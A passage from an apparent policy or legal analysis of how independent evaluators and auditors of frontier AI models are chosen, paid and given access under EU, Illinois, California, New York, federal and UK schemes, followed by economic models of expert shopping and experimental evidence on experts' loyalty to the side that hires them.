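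The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations, leaving out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would reveal the EU's strategic interests. The developer has no right to make its own redactions. The regulation does not list qualified alerts among the items the secretariat must publish, so the public may not learn that the panel has issued one.

### Testing by the Commission and by developers' evaluators

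Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. These experts must meet the panel's basic conditions of expertise and independence. If the Commission appoints a panel member, it must check whether the evaluation could bias any panel task the member already has and, if so, reassign that task.

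These experts can test the model itself, whereas the panel can obtain only documents and information. The draft rule on access to model weights would apply to their evaluations. Article 92 leaves the procedure for selecting the experts to a separate implementing act.

Under the EU's rules, developers arrange most outside testing themselves. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show compliance, commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate any model with systemic risk. The developer picks the evaluator, who must have relevant expertise, testing experience and good information security, and must agree to protect the developer's confidential information. Evaluators control the publication of their findings, within the confidentiality terms they have accepted.

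The Code lets a developer go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to one already assessed and at least as safe. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, it must justify the omission to the AI Office. The exception for failed searches is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers too little time or access may be turned down by good evaluators and then use their refusal to claim the exception.

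### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

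Each developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that no human supervises. The annual audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties surrounding this plan, and assesses its internal controls. Because the developer writes the plan, an auditor could find that it had faithfully followed a weak one, so a court should not treat a clean audit as evidence that the model is safe.

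The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence, but no state body has to approve the choice. The Act forbids the arrangement if either organisation has a financial interest in the other, and neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. For individual auditors, the Act relies on disclosure, requiring the report to list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. The audit provisions do not require a cooling-off period, limit how many years the same auditor can serve, or stop the auditor from selling the developer other services.

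Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. If later cross-examined in court, an auditor without notes would struggle to explain how they reached a conclusion.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, yet even when the Attorney General asks for the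 report, the Act grants access subject to the same redactions. Latham & Watkins put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so a litigant could try to obtain it through a court order.

### California and New York

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organisations". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. Auditors may accept market-rate fees from those companies, but not fees that depend on the results.

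The law does not require companies to hire these organisations. It gives the organisations no right to see a company's records and does not require anyone to publish their findings on a company. The organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence.

The provision of SB 813 that matters most to judges makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier draft that would have presumed a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise. Under the law as passed, a judge or jury can weigh the audit against the other evidence and ask who paid for it. A favourable audit can still help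 a developer in court, which gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

From 1 January 2029, the second law will bar anyone from offering or carrying out a covered AI audit without registering with the agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. They must also refuse an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules.

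An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Neither restriction appears in the digest of the final law, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job at the audited company as soon as the audit ends.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It imposes similar transparency duties but, as Latham & Watkins note, requires no audit comparable to the one in Illinois. Developers in New York can largely choose whom to hire for outside testing and on what terms.

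### Federal bills and the White House accord

Two federal proposals would license outside auditors of AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. It was still a bill in October. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would give the licensing role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing.

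The discussion draft would also protect licensed organisations from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. The UK Supreme Court did the opposite when it allowed clients to sue careless experts. Like the old English immunity, the protection could free an evaluator to report unwelcome findings. But it would also protect an evaluator who carelessly approved a dangerous model, so people injured by the model would have no claim against the evaluator.

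A federal law could partly replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 directs the state agency to look for federal rules that require substantially equivalent audits and incident reports. A developer that follows a designated set of these rules counts as complying with the Illinois Act to that extent. Auditor independence in Illinois may therefore depend on how Congress writes its conflict-of-interest rules.

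Other states have started smaller schemes. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has set up a pilot in which it can approve up to five verification organisations, and that companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has commissioned a study, and Ohio's legislature is considering a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an organisation lost its independence.

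The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues call this arrangement self-regulation and fear it will weaken independent verification. A judge shown an audit under the accord would need to read the contract between the auditor and the company, because the accord cannot be enforced against either.

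### The British alternative: the firm pays but the regulator decides

In British financial regulation, the firm under review pays for the review, but the regulator controls who conducts it. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", often an accountancy or consulting firm. The regulator may appoint the reviewer itself or have the firm appoint one that the regulator has nominated or approved.

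The regulator decides what the review covers and considers possible conflicts of interest before it accepts a reviewer. The firm must cooperate and provide access to its records and staff. The report goes to the regulator, which normally keeps it confidential. The public may therefore learn less than it would from a redacted Illinois audit, even though the regulator learns more.

Illinois could adopt the central idea with a small amendment giving the Attorney General a veto over the developer's choice of auditor. The veto would cost the state little and make it harder for the developer to hire an auditor known to be lenient. But the auditor could still hope for future work from the developer.

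### Two proposals for stricter rules

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking only those the developer had selected. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

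They would give the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They reach no firm answer on how auditors should be paid, and call for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which gives them practical knowledge of the problem and a stake in how lawmakers solve it.

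Kalkar and colleagues would go further by making developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Developers could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of the work. They would not earn more for finding more faults, because a bonus would bias them against the developer.

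They also adopt a rule from Stosz and colleagues (2025) that would bar people from taking part in the evaluation of any company in which they or their immediate family directly hold equity. Verification organisations could not sell the companies they assess advice on fixing problems. American law already restricts financial auditors in this way, because lucrative consulting work can make them reluctant to upset a client.

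The proposal's most useful idea for courts is its procedure for handling missing evidence. Before testing, the evaluator would write a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. A developer that objected to providing some of the evidence would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbiter would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing at the end, the evaluator could report a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence". The report would separate what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess.

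Suppose an evaluator plans ten tests of a model's safeguards, the developer provides the access needed for only six, and the model passes all six. An evaluator who could report only a pass or a fail might write that the model passed every test performed, which is true but misleading. With the third option, the evaluator would report that the model passed six tests and that four could not be done, and explain why. The developer then gains much less by withholding access.

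English experts already have a similar duty to label an opinion provisional when they lack data. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to describe whether the developer has substantially complied, but does not mention auditors who cannot tell. A careful auditor could still report this when describing the information reviewed. A timid evaluator might use "insufficient evidence" to avoid an awkward conclusion, and the finding will change little if the regulator treats it as a pass. A law could address the regulator's response by stating what must follow such a finding, for example a delay to the release or a further order for access.

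### Would strict rules exclude the people who can do the work?

The main objection to strict conflict rules is that few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them learned at the companies that build them. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire. According to the California Assembly's analysis of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised a related concern about an early version of the bill, that auditing was costly and the field still developing. If the rules disqualified most experienced people, the remaining auditors might be independent but easy to fool.

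Independence rules differ in how much expertise they exclude. A ban on fees that depend on the result excludes nobody. A rule against holding shares in the company being evaluated affects only its shareholders, who can still evaluate other companies or perhaps sell their shares. Waiting periods do more harm because they exclude the people with the most recent inside knowledge. A ban on all contracts with any developer would do the most harm, since professional evaluators often need such contracts to access unreleased models.

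An invented case shows how much the regimes differ. An engineer left a developer eight months ago, still owns some of its shares and now works for an outside evaluator. The developer wants to hire that evaluator for an audit:

- In Illinois, the engineer could probably take part if the evaluator itself had no financial interest in the developer, but the report would have to disclose the shares as a conflict.
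- In California, the answer under AB 1405 would depend on whether the shares would reasonably be expected to impair the engineer's independence. The dropped 12-month rule would have settled the matter, because the developer had employed the engineer too recently.
- On the EU's panel, the engineer would have to declare the shares publicly, and the secretariat would decide how to manage the conflict.
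- Kalkar and colleagues would exclude the engineer from this audit but not from audits of other developers.

Supporters of strict rules have several replies to the objection. Both proposals would let organisations form teams or use subcontractors, so no single organisation needs every skill. Kalkar and colleagues also want public investment in training and certification, which should enlarge the pool over time but won't help with the first audits in 2028. The EU panel offers some practical evidence, since the Commission filled all 60 seats despite barring current employees of developers and requiring at least four-fifths of members to come from the EU and its close partners. But advising a regulator part-time is easier to combine with a university job than spending months inside a company, and the panel's rules leave members' employers free to work with developers.

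The objection is therefore strongest against long waiting periods and blanket bans on contracts, and weak against rules on shares and result-based fees. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a kind of dependence that financial rules miss, because evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Teams with more varied backgrounds might help, though Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones.

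### The rules compared

The table covers the main schemes with detailed terms, so it leaves out the federal bills and the White House accord. The scheme in the last row is only a proposal.

| Scheme and status | Who picks | Who pays | Interests that disqualify | What the expert may see | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel: 60 members since June 2026 | Commission | Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | A job or contract with any developer that could affect independence | Documents the Commission obtains, if a third of the panel and the AI Office agree | The panel's secretariat, without confidential material |
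| EU evaluations under Article 92: selection procedure left to an implementing act | Commission | Article 92 does not charge the developer | Lack of independence from any developer | The model, through APIs and other technical means, and source code | Not settled in Article 92 |
| EU code of practice: voluntary | Developer | Usually the developer, or the evaluator from other funds | The evaluator must be independent and qualified | What the developer provides for the evaluation | Evaluator, within confidentiality terms |
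| Illinois SB 315: audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | A financial interest of either organisation in the other | All material reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Developer, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: criteria due by 2028, registration from 2029 | The company being audited | The company may pay market rates, whatever the result | Control by the company; job talks during the audit; other interests likely to impair independence | No right of access under SB 813 | SB 813 has no rule on publishing audit findings |
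| UK skilled person reviews: in force for financial firms | Regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | The firm | Conflicts that the regulator finds unacceptable | The firm's records and staff | Normally nobody; the regulator receives the report |
| Kalkar and colleagues: proposal | Administrator of a common fund | Developers, through the fund | Direct shares held by the evaluator or immediate family; selling advice to the company | What the evaluation plan requires, with an arbiter for disputes | A public statement for everyone, and the full report for the oversight body and, where needed, regulators and courts |

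## Economic models of hired experts

Courts and lawmakers mostly discourage or ban fees that depend on the result, but flat fees can distort evidence too. Expert shopping can mislead a court even when every expert is honest. An evaluator can soften a report to keep a client, or to win one from a stricter competitor. Economists have built mathematical models of each problem. The models show that a distortion would follow from certain assumptions and that certain rules would reduce it. They cannot show how large the distortion is in practice, because economists choose the numbers in them.

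### Choosing among honest experts

Suppose a court wants to know how often a system's safeguards fail, and the true rate is 10%. Honest evaluators reach different estimates because they choose different prompts and attacks. Their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 7% and 13%. Each side privately consults five evaluators and calls as its witness the one whose estimate most helps its case.

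On average, the lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest lies equally far above it. The developer's expert will therefore report about 10 − (1.16 × 3) = 6.5%, and the claimant's about 13.5%. One estimate is twice the other, although nobody has lied. The gap grows with the number of experts consulted:

| Experts consulted by each side | Developer's expert reports | Claimant's expert reports | Average gap |
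|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.5% | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 5.4% | 14.6% | 9.2 points |
| 20 | 4.4% | 15.6% | 11.2 points |

If both sides consult the same number of experts, a judge who takes the midpoint of their two estimates will be right on average. The greater danger is that only one side can afford to consult several experts and present the most favourable one. If the developer consults five evaluators and the claimant consults one, the midpoint falls to about 8.3%, which favours the developer.

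The calculation also assumes that evaluators make independent errors, but many use the same benchmarks and methods. If a shared error caused half the variance in their estimates, the two sides' preferred estimates would be only about 4.9 points apart. But the shared error would push both estimates in the same direction, and the judge would be unable to detect it.

Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, analyzes the same problem for a test with a yes-or-no answer, using the example of a soil test that misses real contamination 25% of the time and wrongly reports contamination in clean soil 5% of the time. If a polluter hires ten experts who each run the test once, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result. If the soil is clean, a claimant would need about 15 experts for a better-than-even chance of a false alarm. Tests usually miss real effects more often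 than they raise false alarms, so shopping for a favorable expert tends to be cheaper for the side without the burden of proof, often the defendant. A developer looking for an evaluator who will fail to break its safeguards is in much the same position as the polluter.

### What disclosure can fix

A judge who knows how many experts a party consulted can correct for the party's selection of the most favorable estimate. If the developer's 6.5% failure rate was the lowest of five estimates, and the judge knows roughly how much evaluators' estimates vary, the judge can add back 3.5 points to get 10%. Without the number of experts, the judge cannot tell whether 6.5% was the only estimate the developer obtained or the lowest of twenty for a system that really fails about 12% of the time. Seeing all five results would be better still, because their average has a typical error of about 1.3 points,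 compared with 2.0 points for the corrected lowest estimate.

Richard Posner, an American judge, proposed that lawyers should have to name every expert they approached before settling on one. Gelbach thinks that disclosure would reduce shopping but not end it, because conflicting results do not always cancel out. Suppose a test raises false alarms 5% of the time and misses contamination 20% of the time, and the judge starts out thinking that contamination is as likely as not. After one positive and one negative result, the probability that the soil is clean is

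(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 23%.

A positive result counts for more than a negative one because false alarms are rarer than misses. A claimant whose first test was negative might therefore pay for a second, even knowing that the court would see both.

To stop shopping altogether, courts would also have to exclude every expert after the first. Gelbach doubts this would be wise. Some parties replace an expert for innocent reasons, such as a badly written report, and a judge who knows about all the tests can learn more from three than from one. Either rule would also rely on lawyers to admit whom they had hired. English judges can make disclosure of the first expert's report a condition of changing experts, which gives the court more information than a count.

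In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), the law professor Christopher Robertson replied to Gelbach that good lawyers rarely need to shop for experts. He points out that each new expert costs hours of work at hundreds of dollars an hour, and that a lawyer can often predict an expert's opinion from past cases. He cites Kesselheim and Studdert (2006), who found that only 21% of doctors who frequently testified about neurological birth injuries split their cases roughly evenly between claimants and defendants.

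Counting the experts consulted would not reveal this kind of selection. Suppose the developer's lawyer could use the past reports of five evaluators to predict their estimates with a correlation of 0.8. By hiring the one with the lowest predicted estimate, the lawyer would get an average figure of 7.2% and could truthfully claim to have consulted nobody else. To detect the selection, the other side would have to compare the evaluator's past results with those of other evaluators who had tested the same systems.

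### Keeping the client

The hope of repeat business can also affect what an expert concludes. In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo analysed this problem in financial auditing. A new auditor has to spend time learning how the client works, and a client that switches auditors has to pay for that again. The existing auditor can therefore charge more in later years than the work costs. Economists call this extra profit a quasi-rent, and an auditor who fears losing it may ignore a problem. But an auditor caught doing so may lose other clients too, and the risk of losing their future fees discourages cheating.

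In simplified form, softening a report pays when

*q* × *V* > *d* × *s* × *R*

Here *V* is the present value of future profits from this client, and *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance that the client leaves. On the other side, *d* is the chance that people discover the auditor softened the report, *s* is the share of other business the auditor would then lose, and *R* is the present value of future profits from all other clients.

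Suppose two AI evaluators each expect $10 million in future profits. Evaluator A expects $9 million of that from one developer, while Evaluator B expects $500,000 from each of 20 clients. For both, an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points. People discover a softened report 20% of the time, and the evaluator then loses 60% of its other business.

- A protects 0.5 × $9 million = $4.5 million by softening its report, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.6 × $1 million = $120,000.
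- B protects 0.5 × $500,000 = $250,000, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.6 × $9.5 million = $1.14 million.

A has a strong financial reason to soften the report, and B has a strong reason not to. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats fees spread over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. But B would also profit from softening the report if the risk of discovery fell below about 4%. Confidential reports and heavy redactions reduce that risk, so they weaken the protection that a large client base provides.

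The argument fits frontier AI less well than accounting. Few companies build frontier systems, so an evaluator that specialises in them cannot have 20 such clients. DeAngelo also assumed that exposure would drive other clients away. An auditor's clients need investors to believe the auditor's reports, but a developer that only needs to satisfy a legal requirement might prefer an evaluator known to be lenient. Exposure would then drive away few clients, or even attract some, unless courts and regulators stopped accepting the evaluator's reports.

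A client can also give an evaluator things other than money, such as METR's access to unreleased models. A large evaluator may employ a team leader whose career depends on one developer and whose incentives are therefore much like A's. A judge should therefore ask what the evaluator and its senior staff would lose if the developer ended the relationship.

### When clients choose which rating to publish

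Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many complicated investments that later collapsed. The companies selling the investments, known as issuers, paid for the ratings. But issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone does not explain why the ratings became inflated when they did.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) explains how published ratings can become too favourable even when every agency is honest. In its model, each agency makes an unbiased estimate, but issuers can see several ratings and disclose only the best. Issuers gain little from this shopping when an asset is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but ratings of complex assets differ enough to make it worthwhile.

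In the safeguards example, if evaluators' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 3, the most favorable of five estimates would be only 0.6 points better than the truth, which might not justify paying four extra evaluators. Evaluators who run an agreed multiple-choice benchmark with identical settings should get similar results, while specialists who each spend a week attacking safeguards by hand may not. Courts should therefore worry more about shopping for evaluators when the evidence depends on open-ended testing.

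In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more competition makes the bias worse. Training more AI evaluators would relieve the shortage, but would also give developers more opinions to choose from. If investors ordered the ratings themselves, the bias would shrink, but the market for information could collapse, for example because each investor waits for somebody else to pay. A regulator that commissions an evaluation on everyone's behalf, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, avoids that difficulty.

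*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Shapiro and Freixas, 2012) also allows credit rating agencies to be dishonest. In its model, agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. An earlier version of the paper finds that agencies inflate ratings more when trusting investors are more common, or when agencies expect to lose less reputation if caught. Both conditions could apply to AI evaluation. A judge seeing an AI evaluation for the first time may be as trusting as those investors, and if the evaluation concerns a rare disaster, years may pass before events prove it wrong.

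The economists' remedies include making issuers pay before they learn the proposed rating and requiring disclosure of every rating an agency produces. An equivalent for AI would be a public register where developers had to list each outside evaluation before testing began. This would stop developers from hiding a strict evaluator's results, though they could still choose a lenient evaluator.

### When two partisans reveal more than one neutral

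Some economists have defended partisan evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts study interested parties who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. They find that a sufficiently sceptical and well-informed decision-maker may not need to hear from opposing sides.

Suppose a developer has measured its safeguards' failure rate, and the judge thinks that 2%, 8% and 20% are equally likely. If developers always kept quiet, the judge would assume the average, 10%. A developer with a result of 2% or 8% would do better to reveal it. The judge can then infer that a silent developer's result was 20%. This reasoning fails if the developer may never have run the test, because a silent developer may then have no result to hide.

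Competition between the parties can help less sophisticated judges. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, a fact that one side wants to hide will help the other, which then has a reason to present it. Competition does not work if both sides want to hide the same fact. For example, a developer and a cloud company might blame each other for a security breach while both hoping that nobody examines the monitoring system they shared.

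Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will search for the evidence. In a simplified version of their model, a regulator tightens a rule if it sees evidence only for tightening, relaxes it if it sees evidence only for relaxing, and leaves it alone if it sees both or neither. Searching for evidence on one side costs $20,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. The regulator can base investigators' pay only on its final decision.

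A single investigator who earns a bonus for any change in the rule has little reason to search both sides. Searching one side produces a change 40% of the time, and searching both raises this only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because the second search may turn up evidence that cancels what the first one found. To make those extra 8 percentage points worth $20,000 to the investigator, the regulator must offer a $250,000 bonus, which costs $120,000 on average. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough.

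The regulator could instead hire two advocates and pay each one only if their side wins. Each wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $83,000 is enough to make the search worthwhile. The regulator pays an average of $20,000 each, or $40,000 in total, for a proper search on both sides. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that also reward the information itself and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

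These results depend on both advocates being able to find the evidence. If the developer's opponent has no access to the system, its search might succeed 5% of the time instead of 40%. The developer's advocate would then win 38% of the time and the opponent 3%. The opponent would need a bonus of about $667,000 to make searching worthwhile, and the regulator would rarely see evidence against the developer even when it existed. A neutral evaluator with full access could then easily reveal more than the two advocates, provided someone other than the developer selected and paid the evaluator.

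The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model are paid according to the outcome, which courts discourage or forbid for experts. The economists' argument therefore supports partisan lawyers better than partisan experts. Lawyers can search hard for evidence that helps their side, while the experts who explain it keep their duty to the court.

Honest experts can still find work in a system where most experts are partisan. The economist Richardson models a market in which law firms know which experts are honest but courts do not. In this model, a firm may hire an honest expert to signal to the other side that it is confident of winning.

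In AI cases, a judge could get the benefits of competition by first giving both sides the same access, for example through a joint expert who runs the tests each side requests. The parties' own experts could then argue about what the results mean.

### Hiding the client from the expert

Robertson (2010) proposes in *Blind Expertise* that an intermediary choose the expert and conceal which side is paying. Blinding in effect enforces the English test of independence, because an expert who does not know who the client is cannot tailor the opinion to either side.

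Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, an account based on Robertson's research that promotes the idea, describes the procedure:

1. A lawyer tells the intermediary what qualifications the expert needs, and supplies the question and the case file.
2. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert who is willing to testify for either side. Robertson suggests a random choice from a pre-screened list.
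3. The expert checks that the file is complete and writes a report without knowing who asked for it.
4. The lawyer reads the report and decides whether to use it. If so, the expert learns who the client is and prepares to testify in the usual way.
5. If the report is unfavourable, the lawyer can keep it confidential and hire an ordinary expert, or settle the case.

The client pays the expert's normal fee. A party that uses a blinded report must also disclose any other blinded reports it obtained on the same question. Otherwise, unfavourable reports stay secret, because lawyers would be less likely to try the procedure if a bad result could be used against them. Lawyers would have a reason to try it if blinded experts were more persuasive. Robertson and Yokum tested whether they are, using mock jurors, in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*.

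Suppose the safeguards in a case were inadequate, blinded experts are wrong 5% of the time, and each side commissions one. The court will hear a wrong blinded opinion and no correct one only if both experts are wrong, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. With a single court-appointed expert of the same quality, the figure would be 5%. This comparison assumes that the experts' errors are independent, and it excludes cases where the developer receives an unfavourable report and hires an ordinary expert instead. In those cases, the court benefits only if it gives the ordinary expert less weight than a blinded one.

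Gelbach and Robertson disagree about whether parties would keep requesting blinded reports until they got a favorable one. Gelbach's soil-test calculation shows that a second report can be worth buying even when the court will see both. Robertson answers that this is true only if the judge knows how often experts err in each direction, and that such error rates are rarely available for medical opinions or estimates of damages. Error rates are also scarce for AI evaluations, so his answer probably applies to most of them. Both agree that full disclosure would prevent repeated requests from misleading the court.

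Practising lawyers have other worries. Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality* objects that the scheme would deprive litigants of control over their cases, and that some experts cannot read studies as critically as litigation requires. The objection about control is weaker against the voluntary version, because a party can ignore the intermediary. The concern about competence is more serious in AI, where an expert chosen at random from a small list might never have tested the kind of system in dispute.

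Blinding would also be hard to maintain. An evaluator who receives internal logs or an unreleased version of a system will guess that the client is the developer, while one who receives only a public account will guess that it is the claimant. The judge could solve this by ordering that any evaluator receive the same access and documents, whichever side is the client. That would also stop the client's lawyers from biasing the report through their choice of documents, which blinding alone does not prevent.

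The intermediary needs repeat business as well. If most of its income came from AI developers, it would have a reason to fill its list with evaluators they liked, even if the evaluators didn't know who was paying. The Civil Jury Project proposes that the intermediary keep a balance of claimants' and defendants' lawyers among its clients and advisers, and separate the staff who choose experts from those who deal with lawyers. A court could check the balance by asking for the intermediary's client list, and could also compare its evaluators' past findings with those of evaluators not on the list.

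## Experiments and surveys on loyalty to the hiring side

Economists model experts as responding to money and the hope of future work. Psychologists have tested whether experts also favor a client just because they think they are on that client's side. Most of the evidence comes from forensic psychology, where experts score offenders on numerical scales, so researchers can measure the bias in points.

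### The same files for two clients

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the files of sex offenders. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The experts received free training on two scales and returned about three weeks later to score files, at $100 each, for what they believed was a large legal case. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes. He told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three main files, and some also scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

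The PCL-R measures psychopathy on a scale from 0 to 40. On each main file, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. Scores on the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, differed in the same direction but by less.

Psychologists usually report such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, gives *d* as 0.55 to 0.85 for the significant PCL-R differences and 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R differences, most of which could have been due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert will score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence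 expert about 73% of the time. The figure would be 54% for a *d* of 0.14 and 50% with no bias.

The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Normal scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. The usual threshold for danger is 30, so a six-point difference can greatly affect the offender.

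The experiment had no group working for a neutral client, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also measured averages, so some experts may not have favoured the side that hired them at all. But the pressure to do so was much weaker than in a real case, because nobody spent months working with the lawyers and both sides' experts read identical files.

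### Why the looser scale moved more

The PCL-R has 20 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and many require a judgement about character, such as whether the offender lacks remorse. An expert who scores three borderline items in the client's favour, by one point each, moves the total by three points without giving any single score that looks unreasonable. Most of the ten Static-99R items are scored from facts such as the offender's age and number of past convictions, so the expert has much less to decide.

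Experts who use a structured scale can still choose how to present the score. Chevalier and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that those who usually worked for the prosecution reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently from those who usually worked for the defence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* explains that guidance on the scale leaves room to disagree about which group of offenders to compare someone with.

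AI evaluations include both kinds of question. Whether a model's attack code runs is close to a Static-99R item, because anyone can run the code to check. Whether an answer would give "meaningful help" to an amateur attacker is more like a PCL-R item, because it requires judgment. Even evaluators who agree that 12 of 300 attempts succeeded may disagree about whether the safeguards are "largely effective" or "unreliable". A judge can reduce bias by asking for the count, the definition of success and the comparison used, and by treating the adjective as the least reliable part of the report.

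### Mixed results from later experiments

Later studies have found the effect less consistently. In McAuliff and Arter (2016), 100 experts read a police interview with an allegedly abused child. Those in the prosecution condition made a higher proportion of statements favouring the prosecution (*d* = 0.84). The difference was clearest when the interview was not blatantly flawed, probably because obvious flaws leave less to interpret.

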